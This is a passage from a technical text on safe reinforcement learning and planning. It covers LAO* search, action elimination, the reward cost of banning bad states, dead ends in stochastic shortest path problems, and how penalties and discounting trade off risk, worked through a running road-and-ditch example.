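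### Searching with optimistic estimates

Given a starting state, the search algorithm LAO* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) can find an optimal policy without evaluating every state. It uses optimistic values throughout the search, which guarantees that the policy it ends with is optimal.

The algorithm needs an optimistic estimate for each state, which planners call an admissible heuristic. For rewards, as Röger and Keller (2018) point out in *Heuristic Search*, this means that the estimate must not be below the true value. Bonet and Hansen, in *Heuristic Search for Planning under Uncertainty*, describe a fast version of LAO* that repeats these steps:

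1. Follow the policy that looks best so far from the starting state.
2. Expand any state on its way that is still unexpanded, by generating the possible next states and giving new ones their optimistic estimates.
3. Update the values of the states that the policy visits, using the Bellman equation.

It stops when the best policy no longer leads to an unexpanded state and the values have converged. The expanded states then form the region $E$, and each unexpanded state lies outside $E$ with its own upper bound.

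On the road with the midpoint, let $q=0.2$ and start every estimate at 10, except for the goal and the ditch, which count as 0 because the trip is over. If the search breaks the tie in favour of the long road, it runs as follows:

| State expanded | Estimate for the long road | Estimate for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 9 | 9 |
| First stretch | 8.1 | 9 |
| Midpoint | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| Second stretch | 8.1 | 7.2 |

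Because the estimate is optimistic, the search has to examine the shortcut before rejecting it. On such a small road, it expands every state where the driver can act. If we add a third road into a town at least five moves from the goal, no policy can earn more than $0.9^4\times10\approx6.6$ from the edge of town, so the third road is worth at most 5.9 at the junction. With this estimate, the search expands no state in the town, however large the town is.

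If the final policy avoids $B$, the ban is loose from the starting state. The amount of computation saved depends on the problem, and Bonet and Hansen caution that the states reachable under an optimal policy may not be a small part of the state space. They also describe algorithms that update an upper and a lower bound for each state and focus the search where the bounds are far apart. These algorithms can bound a policy's error before the search finishes.

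### Ruling out single actions

The same reasoning works one action at a time. MacQueen (1967), in *A Test for Suboptimal Actions in Markovian Decision Problems*, uses an upper bound $U$ and a lower bound $L$ on $V^*$. An action $a$ can't be optimal in state $s$ if

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')<L(s).$$

The left side is at least $Q^*(s,a)$ and the right side is at most $V^*(s)$, so $Q^*(s,a)<V^*(s)$ and a solver can drop the action permanently. On a standard problem about when to replace a car, the test reduced the computation by at least 75 per cent.

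For a ban, $V_C$ can serve as the lower bound $L$ on the safe set. If the test removes every unsafe action there, every optimal policy is safe and the ban is loose. At the junction, the test removes the shortcut only if $0.9u<8.1$, so $u$ again has to be below 9. A tie never passes this test because the inequality is strict.

Solving the problem often produces the bounds as a by-product. Grinold (1973), in *Elimination of Suboptimal Actions in Markov Decision Problems*, points out that linear programming and policy iteration, both common methods, provide them easily. Sladký (2010), in *Identification of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, shows that elimination can identify an optimal policy in finitely many steps, without needing exact values.

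A person who knows a task well may have an estimate of $Q^*$ instead of separate upper and lower bounds. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, study an estimate $Q_H$ that is wrong by at most $\beta$ for any state and action. Their rule keeps an action only if

$$Q_H(s,a)\ge\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-2\beta.$$

This rule never removes an optimal action, because the estimate is at most $\beta$ too low for that action and at most $\beta$ too high for any other, which the rule's $2\beta$ margin covers. Every action it keeps satisfies $Q^*(s,a)\ge V^*(s)-4\beta$, where $2\beta$ comes from the margin and $2\beta$ from errors in the estimate.

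Abel and colleagues state the result for the agent's whole policy at time $t$, which they write as $L_t$:

$$V^{L_t}(s_t)\ge V^*(s_t)-4\beta.$$

This is too strong, since the proof covers only one action at a time. The correct bound for a whole policy is $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total of losing $4\beta$ at every step. A policy can reach this bound even when there is only one state, with a good action that gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that gives $1-4\beta$. If the estimate is $\beta$ too low for the good action and $\beta$ too high for the bad one, the rule keeps both. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.01$, always choosing the bad action then loses 0.4, not 0.04.

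The rule still works as a certificate despite the error in the policy bound. If it removes every unsafe action in the safe set, no unsafe action was optimal, so the ban is loose.

### How tight the bounds must be

With a single OUT state and $E=K$, the certificate holds from every safe state exactly when each unsafe action $a$ in each safe state $s$ satisfies

$$u\le\frac{V_C(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'\in K}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_C(s')}{\gamma\,P(\text{OUT}\mid s,a)}.$$

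This means that taking the unsafe action once is no better than staying safe, even if OUT is worth $u$. At the junction, the right side is $8.1/0.9=9$.

An action that rarely leaves the region may need only a crude bound. Suppose another road from the junction leads with probability 0.99 to a safe stretch worth 8, and with probability 0.01 out of the region. The formula then allows any $u$ up to 108. Bonet and Hansen give a simple upper bound for any discounted problem, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Computing it takes one pass through the states and actions. In this example the bound is 100, which is low enough for this road but too high for the shortcut.

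One can also get a bound by assuming that every action has its best possible outcome. The problem then becomes finding a best path without randomness, which a computer can do quickly. This bound reflects the distance to a goal but not the risk along the way. At the midpoint, the best outcome is that the driver misses the ditch, so the bound is 10 for any $q$ below 1.

Applying the Bellman equation to an upper bound gives another valid upper bound, usually a tighter one. At the midpoint with $q=0.2$, doing this once lowers the bound from 10 to 8, which is enough to show that nothing is lost. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 10 and $\gamma=0.9$, the simple bound is at most 100 too high, and 44 sweeps bring it to within 1 of the true value. At $\gamma=0.99$ it can be 1,000 too high, and the same accuracy can take 688 sweeps. Improving the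 bound at the edge of the region by $n$ sweeps requires only the states up to $n$ moves beyond the edge, but these may already make up most of the original problem.

How accurate the estimate must be depends on how much worse the unsafe actions are. The rule of Abel and colleagues is guaranteed to remove an action only if its loss is more than $4\beta$. At $q=0.2$ the shortcut loses 0.9, so $\beta$ must be below 0.225. At $q=0.11$ it loses only 0.09, so $\beta$ must be below 0.0225. At $q=0.1$ the loss is zero and the rule always keeps the shortcut, even though the ban is loose.

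## How much reward is lost when the original optimum enters the bad states?

When every optimal policy takes an unsafe action, banning unsafe actions lowers the best achievable value. The drop depends on how much reward the best safe policy earns.

### The exact loss

Let $\pi_C$ be an optimal policy of the constrained problem. The shortfall of any policy is the discounted sum of the losses of its actions, so for any safe state $s$,

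$$V^*(s)-V_C(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

Each term compares a driver who can ignore the ban immediately with one who can ignore it only after taking the safe policy's next action.

This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which compares any two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove it with all values multiplied by $1-\gamma$. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work.

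Kakade and Langford stress that it matters which policy's states the average covers. Here it must cover the states the safe policy visits. Take the driver at home with $q=0.05$ and a trip that ends at the ditch. The original optimum drives to the junction and takes the shortcut, which is worth 7.695. The best safe policy takes the bus, worth 7.5. The whole loss is 0.195, because a driver who takes the bus never reaches the junction. Adding up the safe policy's losses along the original optimum's route would add $0.9\times0.45=0.405$ for the long road, giving 0.6, about three times the true loss.

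A designer who has solved both problems can find the loss by subtracting one value from the other. The formula adds to this by showing which decisions account for the loss, and so where a guard rail or a better route would help most.

### Switching before the first unsafe action

We can also bound the loss by following the original optimum $\pi^*$ for as long as it is safe. Let $M$ be the first step at which $\pi^*$ would take an unsafe action, with $M=\infty$ if that never happens. All its earlier actions were safe, so the process is still in the safe set at step $M$. Switching to $\pi_C$ at that moment therefore gives a safe policy, and its value is at most $V_C(s)$. It earns the same as $\pi^*$ before the switch, so

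$$V^*(s)-V_C(s)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\gamma^{M}\big(V^*(s_M)-V_C(s_M)\big)\Big],$$

where runs with $M=\infty$ contribute zero.

The bound is small if the first unsafe action comes late, is unlikely, or gains little over the best safe policy. At $q=0.05$ the gap at the junction is 0.45. If the original optimum reaches the junction only after 20 moves, the ban lowers the expected reward from the start by at most $0.9^{20}\times0.45\approx0.055$. If a road closure sends the driver to the junction on one trip in fifty, and the driver meets no other unsafe choice, the loss is at most $0.45/50=0.009$.

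For the driver at home, the bound is 0.405, but the true loss is only 0.195. The bound is larger because a driver following the switching policy gives up the shortcut only at the junction, after missing the bus. If there were no bus, the bound would equal the true loss.

The bound still holds if the designer replaces $V_C(s_M)$ with the value of any known safe policy, such as stopping the car. If no such value is available, the gap is at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards.

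### What the ban costs on the road

At the junction, with $w=0$ and $q$ between 0 and 0.1, the shortcut is worth $9(1-q)$. For any $q$ above zero, the ban forces the driver onto the long road, so the loss is $0.9-9q$.

| $q$ | $V^*$ | $V_C$ | Loss | Loss per unit of failure probability avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 8.55 | 8.1 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 8.91 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 81 |
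| 0.001 | 8.991 | 8.1 | 0.891 | 891 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | None to avoid |

The last column shows the reward lost per accident prevented. At $q=0.01$, the driver has to take the long road on about a hundred trips to avoid one visit to the ditch, and loses 0.81 each time. Dividing the last column by 0.9, to allow for the one-step delay before the accident, gives the penalty threshold at the junction.

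The ban loses more reward when the shortcut is safer. At $q=0.001$ the original optimum ends in the ditch on only one trip in a thousand, but the ban rules out the shortcut on every trip. So a designer can't conclude that a ban loses little reward just because the original optimum rarely enters a bad state. The switching bound depends on how often the original optimum takes an unsafe action, which it does on every trip here.

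### A jump at zero probability

As $q$ falls towards zero, $V^*$ rises smoothly to 9, but $V_C$ stays at 8.1 and jumps to 9 only when $q$ is exactly zero. The constrained value is therefore discontinuous in the transition probabilities, although the original value is continuous.

To see why $V^*$ is continuous, suppose an estimated model assigns at most a share $\kappa$ of each action's probability to the wrong next states. One application of the Bellman equation then changes the value by at most $\gamma\kappa$ times the range of $V^*$, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. Each further application adds $\gamma$ times the previous change, so the total error is at most

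$$\frac{\gamma\,\kappa\,(\max V^*-\min V^*)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the road example, an error of 0.001 in $q$ changes $V^*$ by 0.009, while this formula gives an upper bound of 0.09.

The same argument works for $V_C$, using the range of $V_C$, if the estimated model gives zero probability to the same transitions as the true model. The safe set and the safe actions are then correct, and the constrained problem is an ordinary MDP on them. If the models differ in which transitions have zero probability, the estimate of $V_C$ can be far off no matter how small $\kappa$ is.

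*Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves similarly that the probability of satisfying a requirement over an infinite run changes continuously with the transition probabilities, as long as the set of possible transitions stays the same. A two-state counterexample shows that continuity can fail when that set changes. At each step, the process moves from the first state to the second with probability $\varepsilon$, and once there it stays forever. The chance of ending up in the second state is 0 if $\varepsilon=0$ and 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$.

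### What this means for estimated models

If a designer estimates $q$ from records that contain no accidents, the estimate is zero and the model permits the shortcut. When $q=0.001$, a thousand trips pass without an accident about 37% of the time. The driver then unknowingly breaks the ban and earns more than the best safe policy would, so the designer can't detect the mistake from the reward.

The opposite mistake is to give an impossible accident a small positive probability. Some statistical methods do this by adding a small amount to every count so that no estimate is zero. The ban then reduces the reward by 0.9 with no gain in safety. If the method gives every transition a positive probability, the deletion algorithm removes every state.

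A single accident proves that an action is unsafe, and the learning algorithm of Castellano and colleagues removes an action once experience shows that it can lead to damage. Safe trips can't prove that an action is safe, however many there are. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that finite samples can't rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability, so statistical guarantees over an infinite run are impossible in general without further assumptions.

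Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, prove such a limit for certifying that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. In their example, the policy reaches the target only through a transition of probability $\varepsilon$, and a learner must observe this transition before it can certify the policy. The number of samples needed grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so no sample size based only on the size of the problem and the desired confidence is always enough. When bad states are banned, the rare transition that a learner may fail to observe is the one that leads into a bad state.

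Kueffner and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learner already knows which transitions are possible. Akshay and colleagues instead assume a known lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every transition probability that isn't zero. If a transition exists, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials is then at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. This falls to $\delta$ or below when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})},$$

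a count that *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses. If $q$ is known to be either zero or at least 0.001, then 2,995 trips without an accident are enough to conclude at the 95% confidence level that it is zero. A problem with 1,000 states and four actions has four million possible transitions. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the requirement to about 18,200 trials of each action, or some 73 million trials in all.

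Engineering knowledge can be an easier source of this information. Chatterjee points out that designers often know which variables an action can change, and only have to estimate how likely each change is. A designer can then set the zero probabilities from the machine's design and estimate the others from data. Allowing a small positive risk of failure would also remove the jump at zero.

### Rare visits and intrinsic fear

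The "fear model" of Lipton and colleagues suits cases where an optimal policy visits the danger zone around a catastrophe with probability at most some small $\varepsilon$. It loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in reward, a bound that grows with the penalty factor $\lambda$. The loss from an outright ban does not grow in the same way.

Suppose the danger zone includes every safe state that has an unsafe action. If the original optimum has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of ever visiting the zone, it has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of ever taking an unsafe action. With total reward rescaled between 0 and 1, the gap in the switching bound is at most 1, so a ban loses at most $\varepsilon$. This result doesn't help at the junction, which is already in the danger zone because it is one move from the ditch.

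The fear model is learned, so it also makes mistakes. If its estimate is wrong by at most $e$ in every state, the error changes any policy's rescaled score by at most $\lambda e$. The policy that scores best under the learned model is then at most $2\lambda e$ worse than the one a perfect fear model would select, when both are scored with the correct penalties. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $e=0.01$, this bound is 0.01.

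A learned model rarely comes with such a guarantee for every state. Lipton and colleagues instead bound the average loss when the fear model has the fewest errors on $N$ labelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is of the order of

$$\lambda\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the classifier is. This version assumes that the agent plans with the true discount factor. A lower one saves computation but adds a term that doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

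The bound is too loose to be of much practical use, because the proof has a constant of 3,200. Even with $d=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the bound only falls below 1, the whole range of the reward, after more than 160,000 examples. It also assumes the examples come from the states that the final policy visits, but the agent collects them while its policy is still changing. An appendix adds a term for this difference.

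The experiments, first published in 2016 and revised in 2018, used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate $Q^*$. These networks learn from stored experience. Once an agent has avoided catastrophes for a while, few examples of them remain in memory, and the network can lose the low value estimates that made the agent avoid them. A large negative reward doesn't help if the examples containing it are gone. The fear model has a separate memory of danger states.

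In a game called Adventure Seeker, a player on a hill earns more reward higher up but can fall off the top. The plain network learned to stay on the hill, then went back to always moving up. With intrinsic fear, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. The penalty factor was 40 and rewards were between 0 and 1, so the $\lambda\varepsilon$ bound is informative only if an optimal policy spends less than 2.5% of its time in the danger zone. This may not hold in a game that rewards players for staying near the edge, so the fact that agents stopped falling doesn't show that the assumption was correct.

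In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, performance depended on the width of the danger zone. With a narrow zone, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A zone of 20 moves worked better, and these agents far outperformed the plain network.

Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games. They counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a zone of five moves and a factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear gave higher scores and fewer lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the plain network scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the score rose but the rate of lost lives stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the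 game may reward trading lives for points. If so, the best policy visits catastrophe states often, and a ban on losing lives would lose a lot of reward.

### Loss to the designer

All these losses are measured in the written reward, which may leave out something the designer cares about. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns reward for a closer shave. The robot earns more by pressing closer at a steeper angle, but going just past the best shave cuts the customer. If the reward doesn't count cuts, banning them lowers the robot's score but improves the result for the customer.

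Suppose entering a bad state does harm $c$, in the same units as the reward, but the reward omits it. Let $F^{\pi^*}(s)$ again be the discounted risk of failure under the original optimum. The designer is better off with the ban exactly when

$$c\,F^{\pi^*}(s)>V^*(s)-V_C(s).$$

The left side is the harm that the ban prevents, and the right side is the reward lost. If the harm is 30, then at $q=0.05$ the ban prevents 1.35 of harm and loses 0.45 of reward, so the designer gains 0.9. At $q=0.01$ it prevents 0.27 of harm and loses 0.81 of reward, so the designer is 0.54 worse off.

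If the designer knows $c$, using it as a penalty for entering a bad state is at least as good as a ban, because the penalised problem still allows every safe policy. At $q=0.01$, the best policy would still take the shortcut, with a value of 8.64 after subtracting the harm. The case for a ban is stronger when nobody can estimate the harm, or when the designer believes that no amount of reward makes up for it.

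A ban can also cover too much. Suppose a barrier along the shortcut makes the ditch unreachable, so $q=0$, but the designer marks the track as a bad state because it runs beside the ditch. The ban then lowers the value at the junction from 9 to 8.1 and prevents no accident. In general, if a designer widens the bad set from $B$ to $B'$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$V^*-V_{C'}=(V^*-V_C)+(V_C-V_{C'}),$$

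where $V_{C'}$ is the best value under the wider ban. If the added states are harmless, the second part is a real loss to the designer. A danger zone around the catastrophe can cause the same problem. In the barber's case, the best shave is only a few moves from a cut, so a heavy penalty on the whole zone would keep the razor away from the customer's face.

Banning one more state can have a disproportionate effect. If the designer bans the second stretch of the long road as well as the track, the deletion algorithm removes the first stretch and then the junction, since neither has a safe action left. A driver at the junction then has no policy that satisfies the ban.

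## What if no policy can avoid the bad states with certainty?

Even without a wider ban, a small risk on the long road leaves the driver at the junction with no safe policy. Suppose the first stretch is icy, so driving on from there leads to the second stretch with probability 0.99 and to the ditch with probability 0.01. The deletion algorithm removes the first stretch in round 1 and the junction in round 2. No policy starting from the junction now satisfies the constraint, so the constrained problem is infeasible there and $V_C$ is undefined.

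### Unsafe starts and empty safe sets

In the icy road example, the second stretch, the track and the goal are still safe. Only the start of the trip lies outside the safe set. The driver's choice there still matters because the shortcut has a 5% risk of ending in the ditch, while the long road has a 1% risk, the lowest achievable.

If noise leaves the safe set of a finite MDP empty, every policy eventually enters $B$ with probability 1. The correctness proof for the deletion algorithm shows that, from any state, every policy has at least some probability $c>0$ of entering $B$ within $N$ moves. This bound applies again after every $N$ moves, so the probability of avoiding $B$ for $kN$ moves is at most $(1-c)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows. Li and colleagues minimise the probability of ever reaching $B$, but all policies are tied on that measure here because the probability is always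 1.

But some of these policies may be much better than others. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 0.001 per step at low speed and 0.01 at full speed. It eventually breaks down at either speed, but its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 90% at low speed and 37% at full speed. To compare the two speeds, the designer has to use how long the machine lasts on average, or its chance of surviving a fixed number of steps.

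A ban can also be infeasible because the model has no safe way to stop. If the driver could park at the junction forever, the ban would be feasible again, with $V_C=0$. This is little help if the driver needs to reach the goal.

### Putting a price on failure

The standard model in automated planning is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which each move has a cost and the agent minimises the expected total cost of reaching a goal, without discounting. The standard theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. This rules out dead ends, which are states from which the goal is unreachable, such as the ditch if the trip ends there.

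Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define three classes of problem that allow dead ends:

| Class | Assumption | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable dead ends (SSPADE) | From a known start, some policy is certain to reach the goal | Lowest expected cost |
| Unavoidable dead ends, finite penalty (fSSPUDE) | Failure costs a fixed amount $D$ | Lowest expected cost, including $D$ |
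| Unavoidable dead ends, infinite penalty (iSSPUDE) | No finite cost makes up for failure | Highest chance of success, then lowest expected cost of successful runs |

When dead ends are avoidable, the definition also requires any policy that might miss the goal to have an infinite expected cost. Minimising cost is then enough to keep the agent away from dead ends. An algorithm that updates every state never converges, because the estimated costs of the dead ends keep growing. A search from the start state with optimistic initial estimates works because it eventually avoids dead ends as their estimated costs grow, but some versions need a modified stopping rule. As with a feasible ban, the agent rejects any lower-cost policy that carries a risk of failure.

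A finite penalty allows such savings. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who has a ticket for a concert in another city and must fly there the same day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive on time. A regular flight is much cheaper, but a missed connection would mean missing the concert. Since missing it costs only the price of the ticket, the regular flight is the sensible choice.

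Simply adding a penalty $D$ at each dead end can make a state with some chance of success rank worse than a dead end. Suppose $D=100$, and the only action in some state costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is $1.01+0.99\times100=100.01$, compared with 100 for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues argue that raising $D$ can't fix this, but in their example the cost of the action rises with $D$. If the action still costs 1.01, raising $D$ to 200 does fix it, because the state's expected cost is then 199.01, which is less than 200. But a designer who thinks failure costs 100 has no reason to set the penalty at 200.

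Their solution is to let the agent give up in any state by paying $D$. If $J(s)$ is the lowest expected cost from $s$ and $C(s,a)$ is the cost of an action, then

$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

Giving up works like an extra action that has cost $D$ and leads straight to the goal, so this is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. The assumption fits the concert, since the ticket holder can stay at home, but it fits a flight through a storm less well, because a pilot can't end the flight safely by accepting the cost of a crash.

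### The penalty on the icy road

The icy road shows what a finite penalty does in a discounted problem with no safe policy. The trip ends at the ditch, with an entry penalty $p$ and $q=0.05$. On the long road, the reward before penalties is $0.9^2\times0.99\times10=8.019$. The driver enters the ditch on the second move with probability 0.01, so the discounted risk is $0.9^2\times0.01=0.0081$. The shortcut still has a reward of 8.55 and a discounted risk of 0.045. The long road is best if

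$$p>\frac{8.55-8.019}{0.045-0.0081}\approx14.4.$$

Without the ice, the threshold was 10. The ice raises it because the shortcut's reward advantage over the long road is now larger and the long road avoids less risk.

| Penalty | Value of the shortcut | Value of the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.55 | 8.02 |
| 10 | 8.10 | 7.94 |
| 14.4 | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| 100 | 4.05 | 7.21 |
| 1,000 | −36.45 | −0.08 |

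When a safe policy exists, the optimal value of the penalised problem stops falling once the penalty passes the threshold. On the icy road, every route carries some risk, so the optimal value falls with every increase in the penalty. Above a penalty of 14.4, it falls by 0.0081 for each additional unit, without limit.

If the driver can park at the junction, parking becomes the best choice when the penalty exceeds $8.019/0.0081=990$, and the value stays at zero for any larger penalty. For penalties between 14.4 and 990, the driver takes the safer route. A designer who wants the car to reach the goal therefore has to avoid setting the penalty too high as well as too low.

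### Success first and cost second

Some failures may be so bad that no one can assign them a finite cost. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan has some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so the climbers can't use expected cost to choose between them. They can instead rank plans by their chance of success and use cost only to break ties.

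The method of Kolobov and colleagues has two stages. The first finds $P^*(s)$, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from $s$. The second keeps only the actions that preserve this probability and changes the transition probabilities to

$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of moving to $s'$ given that the run eventually succeeds. On the icy first stretch, $P^*=0.99$, and on the second stretch, $P^*=1$. The changed probability of moving from the first stretch to the second is $0.99\times1/0.99=1$, so the changed probability of entering the ditch is 0. An ordinary shortest path method then finds the lowest expected cost of a successful run.

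As with the test for a loose ban without discounting, keeping the right actions isn't enough if the agent can wait forever. Kolobov and colleagues rule this out by assuming that policies stuck away from the goal have infinite cost. In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (2012), Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that best policies exist under the same ranking without this assumption, even when some costs are negative. But his method for finding them requires every move before the goal to have a positive cost, so that waiting forever has infinite cost.

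He also shows that when failure has no penalty, minimising expected cost can favour a policy that usually fails. In his example, one action has an initial cost of 1 and leads to success with an overall probability of 0.95. Another has an initial cost of −1 but succeeds with probability 0.05. Including later costs, the expected total is 1.1 for the first action and −0.9 for the second, so minimising expected cost selects the second, which fails 95% of the time. Ranking policies by success probability before cost selects the first action, whose successful runs cost about 1.05 on average.

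Putting success first means that no saving in moves can justify any extra risk. If a footpath at the junction reaches the goal in 50 moves with probability 0.991, it ranks above the icy long road, which takes three moves and succeeds with probability 0.99. Over a thousand trips, the footpath prevents one accident on average but adds about 47,000 moves.

Averaging costs only over successful runs also ignores the cost of failed runs. Suppose two rescue routes each succeed 90% of the time. The mountain route costs 1 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails, while the valley route always costs 2. The mountain route has the lower average cost over successful runs, 1 against 2, but its average over all runs is 5.9, compared with 2 for the valley route.

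*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) uses a criterion called "min-cost given max-prob", under which the driver would take the valley route. It also considers only policies with the highest chance of success, but it includes the costs of failed runs up to the point where success becomes impossible. Stopping there keeps the total finite even if costs continue forever in a dead end, but it omits the cost of any later damage. Because the chance of success still takes priority over cost, the driver would also take the footpath under this criterion.

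Kolobov and colleagues prove that, without discounting, every problem in their model has a finite threshold for the penalty $D$, above which the penalty method and the two-stage method have the same optimal policies. At or below the threshold, an optimal policy can have a much lower chance of success. With $D=4$, for example, an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time has an expected cost of $1+0.5\times4=3$, the same as an action that costs 3 and always succeeds.

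They know of no principled way to choose $D$ in advance, but in their experiments on 21 problems from planning competitions, a guessed penalty of 500 gave the right policy every time, at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the search used rules that recognised most dead ends immediately. Without those rules, the running time grew by orders of magnitude, because the search may have to raise the estimated cost of a dead end one unit at a time.

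### Accepting a stated chance of failure

A designer may find it easier to decide how much risk is acceptable than to assign a cost to failure. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) lets the designer set a limit $\epsilon$ on the probability of never reaching the goal. The agent then minimises cost among all policies within that limit, not only those with the lowest possible risk. The best such policy may have to choose between routes at random.

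Otsubo tested this on a simulated robot that steers around two obstacles inside a walled square, with random steering errors. Otsubo set the failure limit at 5% and ran each policy 100,000 times. The table shows the results for the versions that average cost over successful runs.

| Policy | Average cost of a successful run | Collisions in 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible failure probability | 19.34 | 9 |
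| Failure probability of at most 5% | 16.10 | 3,014 |

The cautious robot usually took a long detour around one obstacle. Accepting more risk reduced the average cost by about 17% but raised the failure rate from about 0.01% to 3%. Otsubo calls the cautious policies too conservative. That judgment is reasonable if a collision only means restarting the run, but not if it injures someone.

Within the limit, differences in risk don't affect how policies are ranked. If $\epsilon=0.05$, a policy that fails 5% of the time ranks above one that never fails, even if it is only slightly better in other respects. The limit can also be infeasible. On the icy road, the lowest possible risk is 0.01, so no policy satisfies $\epsilon=0.005$.

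Averaging cost over only the successful runs creates another problem once some failure is allowed, because the agent can lower the average by abandoning slow runs. Suppose 96% of runs reach the goal at a cost of 10 and the other 4% reach it at a cost of 100, for an average of 13.6. An agent that gives up on the slow runs lowers the average to 10 and fails only 4% of the time, which is within the allowed failure rate. An agent that must maximize its chance of success before minimizing cost can't do this, because giving up would lower that chance.

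The designer has some influence over how the robot fails if the costs of failed runs are included. With those costs included, the robot hit the wall 250 times when a wall collision had a cost of 1 per step, and it stopped hitting the wall when the cost was 100.

### How discounting favours late failures

The theorem that a large penalty leads to the highest chance of success assumes no discounting. In a discounted problem, a sufficiently large penalty makes the agent minimise $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\gamma^T]$, where $T$ is the time of entry into $B$. This expectation depends on when failure happens as well as how likely it is. At $\gamma=0.9$, certain failure after 50 steps has a weight of $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$, less than the 0.01 for a 1% chance of failure now.

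Suppose a mine road also leaves the icy junction. It has no exits and no rewards, and after 50 moves it ends in a flooded pit, another absorbing bad state with penalty $p$. The mine road is worth about $-0.00515p$ and the long road $8.019-0.0081p$. Once the penalty exceeds about 2,700, the best policy takes the mine road. With a penalty of 10,000, the mine road is worth about −52 and the long road about −73, so the driver chooses certain failure over a 99% chance of reaching the goal. Raising the penalty further widens the gap between the two values.

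If no policy can avoid the bad states with certainty, every policy has some discounted risk, and the one with the lowest may be certain to fail. A large enough penalty prevents this outcome when a safe policy exists, because the safe policy's discounted risk is zero.

Raising $\gamma$ can help. With a very large penalty, the long road beats the mine road if $\gamma^{50}>0.01\gamma^2$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.909. If the pit were 500 moves away, the threshold would be about 0.991. Teichteil-Königsbuch points out that nobody can know in advance how high the discount factor must be.

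In one of his test problems, an agent had to cross a grid through doors that could close permanently. Failures on the safer route had a cost of 4 per move forever, compared with 2 on the riskier route. Planners that minimised discounted cost missed the highest chance of success, even when the discount factor $\gamma$ was raised above 0.99, because they accepted more failures if each had a lower cost. Discounting did work in two standard competition problems, where every dead end had the same cost.

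Preferring a late failure is rational if the discount factor describes a real chance that the process will stop. If a trip has a 10% chance of ending safely at each step, a car on the mine road reaches the pit only about 0.5% of the time. The preference is a mistake if the designer chose $\gamma$ for convenience and cares about a failure at step 50 as much as one at step 1.

In that case, the designer can discount the rewards but not the penalty. The long road is then worth $8.019-0.01p$ and the mine road $-p$, so no penalty makes the mine road better. But the best action may depend on how much time has passed, because later rewards shrink while the penalty doesn't. The designer has to add the time to the state or accept a policy that may not be optimal.

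Otsubo uses discounting in a way that avoids rewarding delay. His approximation of the failure probability is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the agent is not at the goal at time } t\}\Big].$$

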